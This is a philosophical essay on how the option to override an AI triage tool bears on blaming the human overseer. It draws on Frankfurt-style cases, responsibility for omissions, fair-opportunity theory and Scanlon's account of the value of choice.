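# Moral responsibility in human-in-the-loop systems: how the option to take control changes who is blamed

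## What it means to have control over an AI system, and to use it

A human-in-the-loop system, loosely defined, is an automated system in which a person approves the outputs, watches the system run or can stop it. Hospitals, militaries and welfare agencies use such systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. When one of these systems causes harm, people tend to look for whoever could have stopped it. How much blame that person deserves is a separate question from how much others assign, but both may depend on what "could have stopped it" means.

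Suppose that an emergency department uses an AI tool to set the order in which doctors see patients. The tool ranks a man with stomach pain as low priority. A nurse is on duty as the overseer, the person whose job is to supervise the system while it operates. The man is bleeding internally, no doctor sees him for three hours, and he dies. Prompt treatment would have saved him. At the inquiry somebody points out that the nurse had control over the tool. That could describe any of these situations, or fail to:

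- In the no-button case, the software sets the queue and gives the nurse no way to change it.
- In the five-second case, the nurse has an override button, but each ranking locks five seconds after it appears, which is too soon for anyone to have read the man's notes.
- In the no-warning case, the button works for as long as the man is waiting, but his readings look normal and nothing else tells the nurse that the ranking is wrong.
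- In the unused-button case, the nurse has the button, the time and the information. The nurse reads that the man's blood pressure is dropping, and leaves the ranking alone.
- In the misused-button case, the nurse has all of that too, presses the button, and moves the man to the queue for minor injuries, where he dies.

### Option, ability and exercise

A control option is a way to intervene that a system gives a person, such as an override button, a veto or a manual mode. It exists whether or not anyone uses it. A person is able to intervene only if they also have the time, information, skill and authority to use the option effectively. Exercising control means steering the system, overriding it, delegating to it or approving its output.

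| Case | Control option | Ability to intervene | Exercise of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | no | no | no |
| Five seconds | yes | no (too little time) | no |
| No warning | yes | no (no information) | no |
| Unused button | yes | yes | no |
| Misused button | yes | yes | yes, wrongly |

So "the nurse had control" is true in four of the five cases if it means a control option existed, in two if it means the nurse was able to intervene, and in one if it means the nurse exercised control.

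*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for means of intervening that only seem to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button or actions that a workplace ignores by default. If the hospital's software logged every override and then discarded it, the nurse would have no more control than in the no-button case. But an option can be unattractive and still be real, as when a nurse can change the queue only by waking a bad-tempered consultant.

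Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise hold that overseers can intervene only if they can recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it. The nurse with five seconds and the nurse with no warning are both in that position, and an inspector who checked only that the button worked would miss it.

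### The control condition and the epistemic condition

Philosophers usually say that a person is morally responsible for something only if it was suitably under their control (the control condition) and they knew, or should have known, what was at stake (the epistemic condition).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the condition with an example. John presses a button on the wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of four things: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it, and that he has an alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements, especially the last. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He loses that excuse if his ignorance was his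 own fault, for instance because he walked past a sign that explained what the button did.

The no-warning nurse has John's excuse, and can lose it in the same way. If the nurse had muted the alerts at the start of the shift, any blame for the death would be derivative, meaning that it would come from that earlier choice. Cases that fall between these two are harder. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that one of its operators testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose. She was warned, in a sense, but whether she should have known what the warning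 meant is a separate question. Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires that a person actually foresaw the harm or only that a reasonable person would have.

Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for moral responsibility. Some, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, treat knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. On their view, the nurse who received no warning lacked control, rather than having control and an excuse.

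Whether the nurse who leaves the button unused meets the control condition depends largely on how the condition is worded. Sterz and colleagues require a morally responsible overseer to have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation. Self-control is the ability to settle on any available action and follow through, which severe sleep deprivation can prevent, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A nurse with a working button has causal power whether or not the nurse presses it, so the nurse who leaves it unused meets the control condition on this wording.

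In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) word the causal requirement differently, saying that the overseer must have caused or contributed to the harm. On this wording, it matters whether leaving a button alone counts as contributing to a death, and philosophers disagree about when an omission is a cause. Sarah Sterz and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers, so the difference is probably only one of phrasing. It still shows where having control differs from using it. Harry Frankfurt's argument that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise also challenges the wording in terms of power.

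### Senses of "responsible"

Being causally responsible for something only means having helped to bring it about. The tool's ranking kept the man waiting, so the tool was causally responsible for his death, and so was the nurse who sent him to the wrong queue.

Moral responsibility is the relation to an outcome that makes a person a proper target of praise or blame for it, and the control and epistemic conditions are conditions on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* separates it from causation with the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The no-button nurse almost certainly lacks moral responsibility for the death. (If everybody else lacks it as well, the death falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.)

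Blame is a negative judgement or response, as when the dead man's sister is furious with the nurse. She can be furious even with a nurse who had no button, so blame and moral responsibility need separate names.

A person is answerable for something when others can justifiably demand an explanation of it from them. If a patient waits three hours, for example, the ward manager can ask the nurse why. The reply "his readings were normal" may fully explain the wait without showing that the nurse was at fault. Philosophers also use the word in narrower, more technical senses. David Shoemaker, for example, ties it to a person's evaluative judgements.

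Liability is legal responsibility, as when a court orders the hospital to pay the man's family. It typically involves fault. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg divided fault into three parts: the act caused the harm, the act made harm inappropriately likely, and the resulting harm was of the kind the act had made likely.

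In everyday use, "the nurse was responsible for the waiting room" can also just describe the nurse's job. In this sense, it was true at the start of the shift, before anything had gone wrong. People can easily conclude from this duty alone that the nurse is to blame for whatever happened in the room, without checking whether both conditions are met.

### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the idea of a person who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, and that the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the person in the loop also supplies feedback for training the system. In stricter usage, a system with a human in the loop acts only with a person's approval, a system with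 a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes, and a system with a human out of the loop acts with no chance for anyone to intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They point to two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation: at one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. They argue that the second step gives the person a different kind of causal role, because silence now allows the action instead of blocking it. The scale presents the change as one more increase in the machine's authority.

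The nurse with an override button is on the loop, because the queue forms without the nurse's help. The nurse with no button is out of the loop. The five-second nurse is formally on the loop, but Human Rights Watch was stricter about a similar problem in its early work on robotic weapons. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if that person's supervision was too limited to matter.

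This distinction affects what counts as leaving control unused. If the tool could not place anyone until the nurse clicked "accept", a nurse who clicked without reading would have exercised control, though carelessly, whereas a nurse on the loop who does nothing has not exercised it. Baum and Laux hold that when a person on the loop watches and deliberately does not intervene, this makes no causal difference to that output. They add that the watching still matters, because it certifies the output and means that the person would have stopped a defective one. That fits a vigilant nurse and a correct ranking, but it fits badly in the case of the unused button, where the nurse saw a defective ranking and let it stand.

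No arrangement for human control guarantees much by itself. Approving every decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it becomes rubber-stamping as the volume rises, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), while monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same decline among users of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. The agents keep asking for permission, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

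### Why organisations put a person there

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why policymakers might want a human involved in an algorithmic decision. They include protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the system down and preserving jobs. Two of the nine reasons matter most for blame.

One reason to give a person control over an AI system is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud, and it charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The comparison is rough, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a high error rate. But human review is worthwhile even if it catches only some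 of the errors.

The other reason is to have someone who is liable or morally responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be legitimate if the person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision, which is close to the ability to intervene. They also describe people who lack this ability and whose function is to absorb liability when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang coined the term "liability sponge" for such people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight policies push front-line staff toward this role by shifting responsibility to them from agency leaders and vendors. These staff have little say over the design and political aims that usually cause the harm.

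The purposes of catching errors and having someone to hold responsible need not conflict. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If they are right, whatever equips a nurse to catch an AI system's errors also makes it fair to hold the nurse responsible for missing them. But time, training and good information cost more than a button and a name on the rota, though those two alone may be enough to give people someone to blame.

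### Should an unused option change blame, and does it?

Whether an unused control option changes how much blame people assign is an empirical question, separate from the normative question of whether it changes how much blame a person deserves. People might heavily blame the nurse who had only five seconds to act, or excuse the nurse who had a button and didn't use it, and be wrong in either case.

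Philosophical argument bears directly on what people deserve. We can use it to test whether principles are consistent with each other and to find counterexamples to them, but not to predict what a jury or a grieving family will do.

In vignette experiments, participants read versions of a story that differ in one or more details and then rate those involved. An experimenter who compares the no-button nurse with the unused-button nurse has changed both the option and the ability, and cannot tell which affected the ratings. Comparing the no-button nurse with the five-second nurse comes closer to isolating the option. The ratings do not show that participants are right, but they can provide evidence against philosophical arguments that rely on claims about what everyone would say.

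Other experiments make participants the overseers. Faas and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone, varied how many actions each could choose from, and asked how responsible they felt after a crash. Their answers don't show whether they were responsible, since an overseer can feel responsible without being so. Experiments like this also help with the normative question when they record what participants manage to do, because they show whether a button and a few seconds are enough to make someone able to intervene.

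In games with real money, participants can punish someone by cutting that person's earnings, so blame has consequences that a rating on a questionnaire doesn't. The stakes are still small compared with a death in a hospital. Accidents and verdicts have real stakes, but researchers can't compare an accident with one that was identical except for the button. Statutes provide limited evidence about both who should be held responsible and who is. They record legislators' view of who should be liable, which then affects whom prosecutors and courts pursue.

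## Whether blame requires that a person could have done otherwise

The nurse with no override button can say, "There was nothing I could have done." This is a good defence, and the principle of alternative possibilities would explain why: a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. If the principle is true, a nurse who had no alternative is not to blame, unless the nurse caused that situation, and an override button matters to blame because it can give the nurse an alternative. If the principle is false, what the nurse could have done may matter less than how the nurse came to act.

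The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives several arguments for the principle, two of which concern blame. The first relies on the idea that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is to blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, which implies that she could have refrained. The second comes from David Widerker. Suppose Maggie blames Trent for coughing loudly during her lecture, but he coughed because an insect flew into his mouth. If Trent asks her what he should have done instead, she has no answer, so her blame seems out of place.

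### Frankfurt's counterexample

In the 1960s almost no philosopher questioned the principle that a person is to blame for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that it is false. He thought it seems true because, in the examples that come to mind, whatever leaves a person no alternative also makes them act, as a hypnotist's suggestion does. He looked for cases in which something removes the alternatives without producing the act.

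He started with threats. Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. If Jones panicked and forgot his earlier decision, he acted out of fear and isn't responsible. But suppose he would have given in to the threat, as any reasonable person would, and yet acted purely on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt held that this Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. The obvious objection is that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so he did have an alternative. Frankfurt therefore changed the example:

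1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will force Jones to decide and act as he wants, by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain.
3. Jones will therefore perform the action whatever he is inclined to do at first.
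4. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons and performs it. Black never does anything.

Black can predict the decision because, say, Jones's face has always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not existed. According to Cova (2017), most people asked about such cases in studies agree.

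If the example works, responsibility does not require an available alternative, because Jones is responsible and has none. A lack of alternatives still excuses people in many ordinary cases, but only when it helps to explain what they did. Frankfurt's replacement principle was that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

### The dilemma defence and the flicker of freedom

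Defenders of the principle have challenged Frankfurt's example by asking how Black knows when to step in. He relies on a sign, such as the twitch. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something determined Jones's decision before he made it, and philosophers who think that determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving the sign, so he had an alternative. Either way, the example fails to show a responsible person without alternatives. Robert Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet developed versions of this "dilemma defence".

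John Martin Fischer answers the first half by granting, for the sake of argument, that Jones may not be responsible if his choice is causally determined. But Black did nothing, so if Jones is excused, it is not because Black closed off his alternatives.

Derk Pereboom describes a case in which Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe could decide against it only if a strong moral reason came to mind, and nothing determines whether one will. A device in his brain would make him cheat if such a reason did occur to him. None does, and he cheats on his own. Because the device is triggered by something Joe would need in order to decide otherwise, it can remove his alternatives without relying on a sign that guarantees his choice. Alfred Mele and David Robb offer a case that uses no sign. A process in Jones's brain will produce a particular decision at a set moment unless he makes it himself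 at that moment. Critics reply that blocking every other path through Jones's brain is hard to distinguish from determining his choice.

This part of the dispute is unsettled, but it is mostly about determinism. The first half of the dilemma has little force for someone who thinks people can be responsible in a deterministic world, and the people running a hospital inquiry would decide whether to blame the nurse without first settling whether determinism is true.

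A different reply is that Jones did have a small alternative. He could have failed to perform the action *on his own*, in which case Black would have made him perform it. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argues that they are too weak to matter. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled what Jones did, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for what he did freely. Some defenders of the flicker answer that it only needs to be a sign that nothing determined Jones's choice. Others say that not deciding on his own to act would already count as refraining.

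Even people who keep the principle have reason to ask for more than a flicker. Michael McKenna considers a stricter version, on which the alternative must be under the person's control, less bad than what they did, and reasonable for them to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the last requirement with Kurt, who steals a colleague's lunch when he could have sat down and whistled a tune. Whistling was possible, but it doesn't help to explain why he is to blame for the theft. An override hidden in a settings menu that the nurse had no reason to open would be an alternative of much the same kind. (McKenna himself thinks that a suitable Frankfurt case defeats even the stricter version.)

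A third group of philosophers points out that Jones keeps a general ability to do otherwise, just as a driver stranded without a car keeps the general ability to drive. This protects the principle from Frankfurt's counterexample. But the no-button nurse also has a general ability to press an override button, since the nurse knows how, so the principle would no longer explain why "I had no button" is an excuse.

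### Guidance control and regulative control

If alternatives don't make Jones responsible, something else about the case must. In 1998 Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that he has guidance control, which depends on how the act actually came about, but lacks regulative control, which includes the power to bring about a different course of events. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor is happy to let her. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have turned the car right. Sally has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

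Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, sets out their two conditions for it, both of which concern the "mechanism", or kind of process, that produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis.

- **Ownership.** The mechanism must be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own largely by accepting that others can properly hold them responsible for what results from it.
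- **Moderate reasons-responsiveness.** Keep the mechanism and the laws of nature the same, and imagine various situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise. The person must recognise such reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. In at least one of those situations, the person must also do otherwise for that reason.

Jones meets both conditions. He deliberated in the normal way, and that way of deliberating would have led him to act differently in some situations where he had better reasons to. Black isn't part of the mechanism, so we can leave him out when we imagine those situations.

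The nurse who moves the bleeding man to the minor-injuries queue probably meets these conditions too. Perhaps that nurse would have noticed a colleague's protest or a worse reading, and in at least one such case would have left the man where he was. One case is enough to satisfy the second half of the responsiveness condition. A nurse who clicks through every prompt by reflex may still fail it, if nothing on the screen could have stopped the click. Any blame would then have to rest on whatever the nurse did earlier to let the habit form.

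### When the wrong is a failure to act

Sally and Jones both act, whereas an overseer who lets a bad ranking stand usually fails to act, and Frankfurt's argument is much less convincing for failures to act. In Fischer and Ravizza's best-known example, Sharks, John is on a beach and notices a child in trouble out at sea. He thinks he could get there in time, but he can't be bothered to try, and the child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks between him and the child would have eaten him if he had swum out.

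The sharks, like Black, never intervene. Yet most philosophers who have written about the case think that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. Peter van Inwagen had earlier described a man who watches a robbery from his house and decides not to call the police, unaware that every phone in the city is dead. He too seems to have an excuse for not calling, though not for failing to try.

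These cases suggest that people can be responsible for an act they couldn't have avoided, but not for failing to do something they couldn't have done. Fischer at first explained this asymmetry by saying that people who omit an act have no act to guide, so the only control they could have is regulative control.

Frankfurt answered with a version of the beach case that philosophers now call Sloth. Instead of sharks, this version has someone who is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help if he had seriously considered it. John never does, and the child drowns. John couldn't have saved the child here either, but he does seem responsible for not doing so. This led Fischer and Ravizza to give up the simple asymmetry. In their later account, responsibility for failing to save someone has two stages. John's own reasons-responsive mechanism must produce the way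 he moves or stands still, and what happens to the child must be sensitive to how he moves. The second stage holds in Sloth but fails in Sharks, where the child would have drowned even if John had dived in.

Clarke agrees about both cases but thinks Fischer and Ravizza's account goes wrong elsewhere. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and a villain will open the gate if anyone attempts a rescue. Fischer and Ravizza say that opening the gate would start a new causal sequence, and that we should assume no such sequence occurs when we test whether John could have made a difference. They conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. Clarke finds this implausible because John would have an excuse if an excited shark would have rammed the gate open, and it shouldn't matter whether a shark or a man opens it.

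Clarke suggests a simpler test, that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. He makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability. John passes the test in Sloth and fails it in both shark cases. Passing isn't sufficient for responsibility. When someone decides not to act, Clarke also requires that they are responsible for the decision and had the power to form the opposite intention.

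According to Clarke, omissions should need a special test because an action is an event in which someone exercises control, whereas most omissions are simply absences of actions. We shouldn't expect a theory of actions to cover those absences, just as we wouldn't expect a theory of animals to cover the absence of a lion.

Swenson (2016) objects in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* that if sharks that never bite can excuse John, it is unclear why Black, who never intervenes, can't excuse Jones. His series of cases starts with Sharks, moves through the penned sharks and Sloth, and ends with a John who rescues the child but could not have refrained from doing so. Swenson thinks no step makes a difference in principle, so anyone who excuses John in the first case should doubt that he is responsible in the last.

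He also objects to Clarke's view in particular. Suppose Black would step in only after Jones had formed an intention to vote for anyone other than candidate A. Jones votes for A on his own, knowing that he is thereby refraining from voting for B. On Clarke's test, Jones can't be responsible for refraining from voting for B, because Black would have stopped him if he had intended to vote for B. But if Frankfurt is right, Jones can be responsible for voting for A.

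A nurse in the loop could easily be in the same position. Suppose the tool places nobody until the nurse clicks "accept" or "reject", but a fault makes the software record either click as an acceptance. The nurse knows the ranking is wrong and clicks "accept". It would be strange to hold the nurse responsible for accepting the ranking but not for failing to reject it. This seems to me the most serious problem for Clarke's view, since many approval screens offer this kind of choice.

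Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, accepts Swenson's claim that the cases stand or fall together but draws the opposite conclusion, that John is responsible in all of them, including Sharks. One of Cyr's reasons is that determinism may be true and may rule out the ability to do otherwise. In that case, if responsibility required that ability only for omissions, people would be responsible for their actions but never for omissions such as failing to feed their children. Cyr admits that his verdict on Sharks looks wrong at first, but notes that lay opinion on the case is mixed.

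### Sartorio's two buttons

Carolina Sartorio tries to explain the difference between acts and omissions by what they cause. In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004), she describes a chemical plant that will explode unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. Neither can find out what the other will do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine replaces one of the workers, but the button it is supposed to press sticks.

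In both versions, one worker would have achieved nothing by pressing a button, because the other button was not pressed. Sartorio concludes that the worker's failure to press did not cause the explosion in either version. If it did, John's failure to dive in would also be a cause of the child's death, even if there were a concrete wall, strong currents and explosives as well as sharks.

But she thinks that the worker is responsible for the explosion when the other worker also fails to press a button, and not when the other button is stuck. If each worker could use the other's failure as an excuse, nobody would be responsible for a disaster that happened only because both behaved badly. Their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each is responsible for that. When the other button is stuck, the remaining worker is lucky, and is responsible only for not trying.

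In later work Sartorio added that an act can cause an outcome that was going to happen anyway, while an omission can't. Someone who shoots a man causes his death even if a second gunman was waiting. But someone who stays on the beach only lets an existing danger continue, and if diving in would not have helped, staying there didn't cause the death. This gives her a reason for treating acts and omissions differently, whereas Clarke relies mostly on judgments about cases. Her account is weakest in explaining the contrast between the two versions of the plant case. She says that a mechanical failure somehow removes the worker's responsibility and a human failure doesn't, but she leaves a full explanation to a theory of moral luck.

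The verdict about acts can also be disputed. Van Inwagen held that people are responsible for a consequence of what they did only if they could have prevented it. In William Rowe's counterexample, a person throws a switch that sends a train down a track where a dog is tied up. The person doesn't know that somebody else was ready to throw the switch if they didn't. The dog would have died either way, but Rowe holds the person who threw the switch responsible for its death.

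### The disconnected override

Suppose the inquiry in the unused-button case finds that a loose cable had disconnected the override button. If the nurse had pressed it, the button would have lit up, but the queue would have stayed the same. The nurse did not know this. With that change, the case is very close to Sharks.

It matters whether the nurse had another way to help. If a doctor was within earshot, the nurse could have saved the man by calling out, and the loose cable is no excuse for failing to do that. Assume, then, that the button was the only means of getting him seen in time. The accounts disagree about whether the nurse is responsible for his death:

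| Account | Responsible for the death? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | No | Pressing the button would not have changed the outcome |
| Clarke | No | A nurse who intended to move the man up the queue would have been unable to |
| Sartorio | No, if the cable simply worked loose | The nurse's failure to press did not cause the death |
| Cyr | Possibly | The loose cable played no part in the nurse's decision |

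Sartorio's answer may change if somebody else was at fault. Suppose a technician should have reconnected the cable that evening but didn't bother. The technician can say that the nurse wouldn't have pressed the button anyway, and the nurse can say that the button wouldn't have worked. By the reasoning of the two-buttons case, neither excuse succeeds and they share responsibility for the death. Some readers will find it odd that the nurse's responsibility should depend on why the cable was loose, when the nurse knew nothing about it. But Clarke's test, applied to the nurse and the technician separately, might excuse them both.

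Blame for not trying is much easier to justify. The nurse could have pressed the button, even though pressing it would have done nothing, so the nurse can be blamed for not trying even if Frankfurt was wrong to reject the principle of alternative possibilities. A nurse with a working button would deserve the same blame for not trying, since both nurses had the same information and made the same decision. Anyone who thinks the two nurses deserve equal blame overall has to say either that the death adds nothing to the blame deserved by the nurse with the working button, or that the nurse with the broken button is also responsible for the death.

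The nurse may have made the decision because they thought the man was exaggerating, trusted the tool too much, or did not care what happened to him, and these attitudes deserve different responses. Cyr quotes Clarke's remark that omissions show "what we care about, and sometimes what we don't care enough about." An attitude can be open to criticism even when the person had no option to take control. A nurse with no button who watched the man get worse and felt nothing would be callous, but that would not make the nurse responsible for his death.

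The loose cable also affects what an inquiry has to find out. If the nurse had moved the man to the wrong queue, the inquiry could blame the nurse without establishing what else the nurse could have done, at least if Frankfurt is right. To blame the nurse for failing to save him, it needs to know whether the button worked. It could not learn this from a log showing that the nurse never pressed the button. *Omissions Moral Luck and Minding the Epistemic Gap* argues that holding people responsible for omissions involves this kind of gap in knowledge, and that we often fail to close it.

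## How opportunity and earlier choices can ground responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control depends on how a person came to act. Other theories start from the person's chance to avoid the harm. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in 1961 that we should punish people only if they had, when they acted, the normal capacities to obey the law "and a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities." On that view, a working override button matters because it can give the nurse such an opportunity, whether or not the nurse presses it.

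### Capacity and fair opportunity

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) develop Hart's remark into a theory of both moral and criminal responsibility. They hold that someone is to blame for a wrong only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it, which requires both normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise that something is wrong and to act on that recognition. A person with a severe mental illness may lack it. Situational control means that circumstances leave the person a fair chance to use that ability. Someone who drives a getaway car because the robbers have threatened their child is competent but lacks situational control. The nurse with five seconds also lacks situational control, because there is too little time.

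A person must have these capacities to be responsible, but need not have used them. If blame required people to use their capacities properly, we could never blame anyone who knew what was right and did something else, whether from weakness or on purpose. Likewise, if the nurse reads that the man's blood pressure is dropping and could press the button, not having pressed it is no excuse.

An opportunity can be fair even if taking it is unpleasant. For threats, Brink and Nelkin point to the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states. It excuses people who gave in to a threat that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, unless they were responsible for getting into that position. By this standard, having to wake a bad-tempered consultant is no excuse. Nurses have a better excuse if their hospital sacks them for overriding the tool, though probably not a good enough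 one when a man is bleeding to death.

Brink and Nelkin also require more of the person's capacities than Fischer and Ravizza do. For Fischer and Ravizza, it is enough that the person would act on a good reason in at least one possible situation. Brink and Nelkin object with Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobe who will not leave the house even for a daughter's wedding, but would leave if it were on fire. Being able to leave in a fire doesn't show that this person could have gone to the wedding. Brink and Nelkin instead require that people regularly recognise and act on sufficient reasons, and they deliberately leave "regularly" vague.

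Both competence and situational control come in degrees, so responsibility does too. A nurse with twenty seconds to read the notes has a better opportunity than a nurse with five seconds, and a worse one than a nurse with ten minutes. American criminal courts mostly choose between guilty and not guilty, and leave partial excuses to sentencing, where judges may ignore them. Brink and Nelkin would prefer a third verdict for defendants who are guilty but only partly responsible. They also suggest that competence and circumstances may interact. Teenagers resist peer pressure less well than adults, so the same pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult. Similarly, twenty seconds may be a fair opportunity for an experienced triage nurse but not for one in their first week.

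This theory keeps the principle of alternative possibilities, but interprets it so that Frankfurt's Jones could have done otherwise. Jones had the general ability to do otherwise, and because Black did not intervene, nothing actually impaired that ability or his opportunity to use it. The theory also requires opportunity, so it still excuses the no-button nurse, who has only the general ability. The loose cable is harder to classify. Like Black, it never obstructs anything the nurse tries to do, but it is also a defect in the only means of helping, and the theory needs a criterion for which of these facts matters.

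Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the theory cannot explain why it matters morally that someone doesn't know they are doing wrong. Suppose two nurses have the same abilities, the same amount of time and the same override button. One knows that leaving the tool's ranking alone is wrong. The other believes it would be wrong to intervene, because trainers said that overriding the tool endangers other patients. Both could have worked out the truth, so the theory seems to imply that they are equally blameworthy, but many people would blame the misled nurse less. A defender could reply that bad training made the misled nurse's opportunity worse. That may well be right in this case, but the reply is weaker if the nurse formed the false belief independently.

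### The value of having a choice

Having an opportunity can also affect whether people can legitimately complain about what happens to them. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) starts from the reasons people have for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. A diner who picks from the menu is more likely to get something they enjoy. An anniversary present means more if the giver chose it. Refusing someone a choice can also insult them by implying that they aren't competent to make it. People can therefore reasonably demand that institutions give them choices under decent conditions. An institution that does so may have done enough for them, even if they end up badly off.

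His main example is a town that has to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer. Some chemicals will escape and damage the lungs of anyone nearby who is sensitive to them. The officials put up fences and signs, and warn people in every way they can to stay indoors. Three people still get hurt:

- A man who somehow never hears the warnings goes for his usual walk.
- A woman hears the warnings but is curious, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.
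- A man hears the warnings, forgets them, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by.

Scanlon thinks the curious woman cannot complain because she had the choice and good conditions for making it. He rejects the explanation given by what he calls the Forfeiture View, that people give up their right to complain about an outcome when they knowingly pass up a chance to avoid it. The man who forgot also had the choice and good conditions for making it, and Scanlon holds that he can't complain either, although he never decided to take a risk. The man on his walk is different, because nobody managed to make what happened to him depend on his choice. The officials did enough for him only in the sense that they could not have done more without an unreasonable burden.

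So an option can count against someone who never considered it, but its value depends on the conditions. Scanlon lists lack of knowledge, lack of time, fear and distress among the things that reduce the value of a choice. The option therefore has almost no value for the nurse with five seconds or the nurse with no warning.

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve criticises both views. He points out that the man who forgot is not a counterexample to the Forfeiture View, which says only that an informed choice is enough to lose one's complaint. Carelessness might be enough as well. He also asks what good the warning did the curious woman, since it was what made her curious. Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to want such warnings. Voorhoeve replies that officials can often predict how people will respond to a warning, and should take this into account.

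Voorhoeve grants that the Forfeiture View can explain why many people would put the uninformed walker's safety before the curious woman's. But he rejects it too, because it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own bad choices. Suppose the officials must choose between two plans. If they warn everyone, one curious person will visit the site and ruin her lungs. If they spend the money on a cover for the waste, a walker who missed the warning will cough for a week, and nobody else will get hurt. On the Forfeiture View they should warn everyone, because only the walker could complain about the harm he suffered. Voorhoeve would choose the cover. He proposes that the value of an opportunity depends both on what people could achieve with it and on how likely they are to use it well. If a hospital knows that nurses at four in the morning accept nearly every ranking, it can't treat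 their override button as full protection for them, let alone for the patients.

Applying this to the nurse takes some care, because in the waste example the person with the choice is also the person who gets hurt, while in the emergency department the nurse has the choice and the patient dies. The button therefore does not weaken the complaint of the patient's family. It can weaken only the nurse's own complaint about a burden such as a disciplinary penalty or a damages claim.

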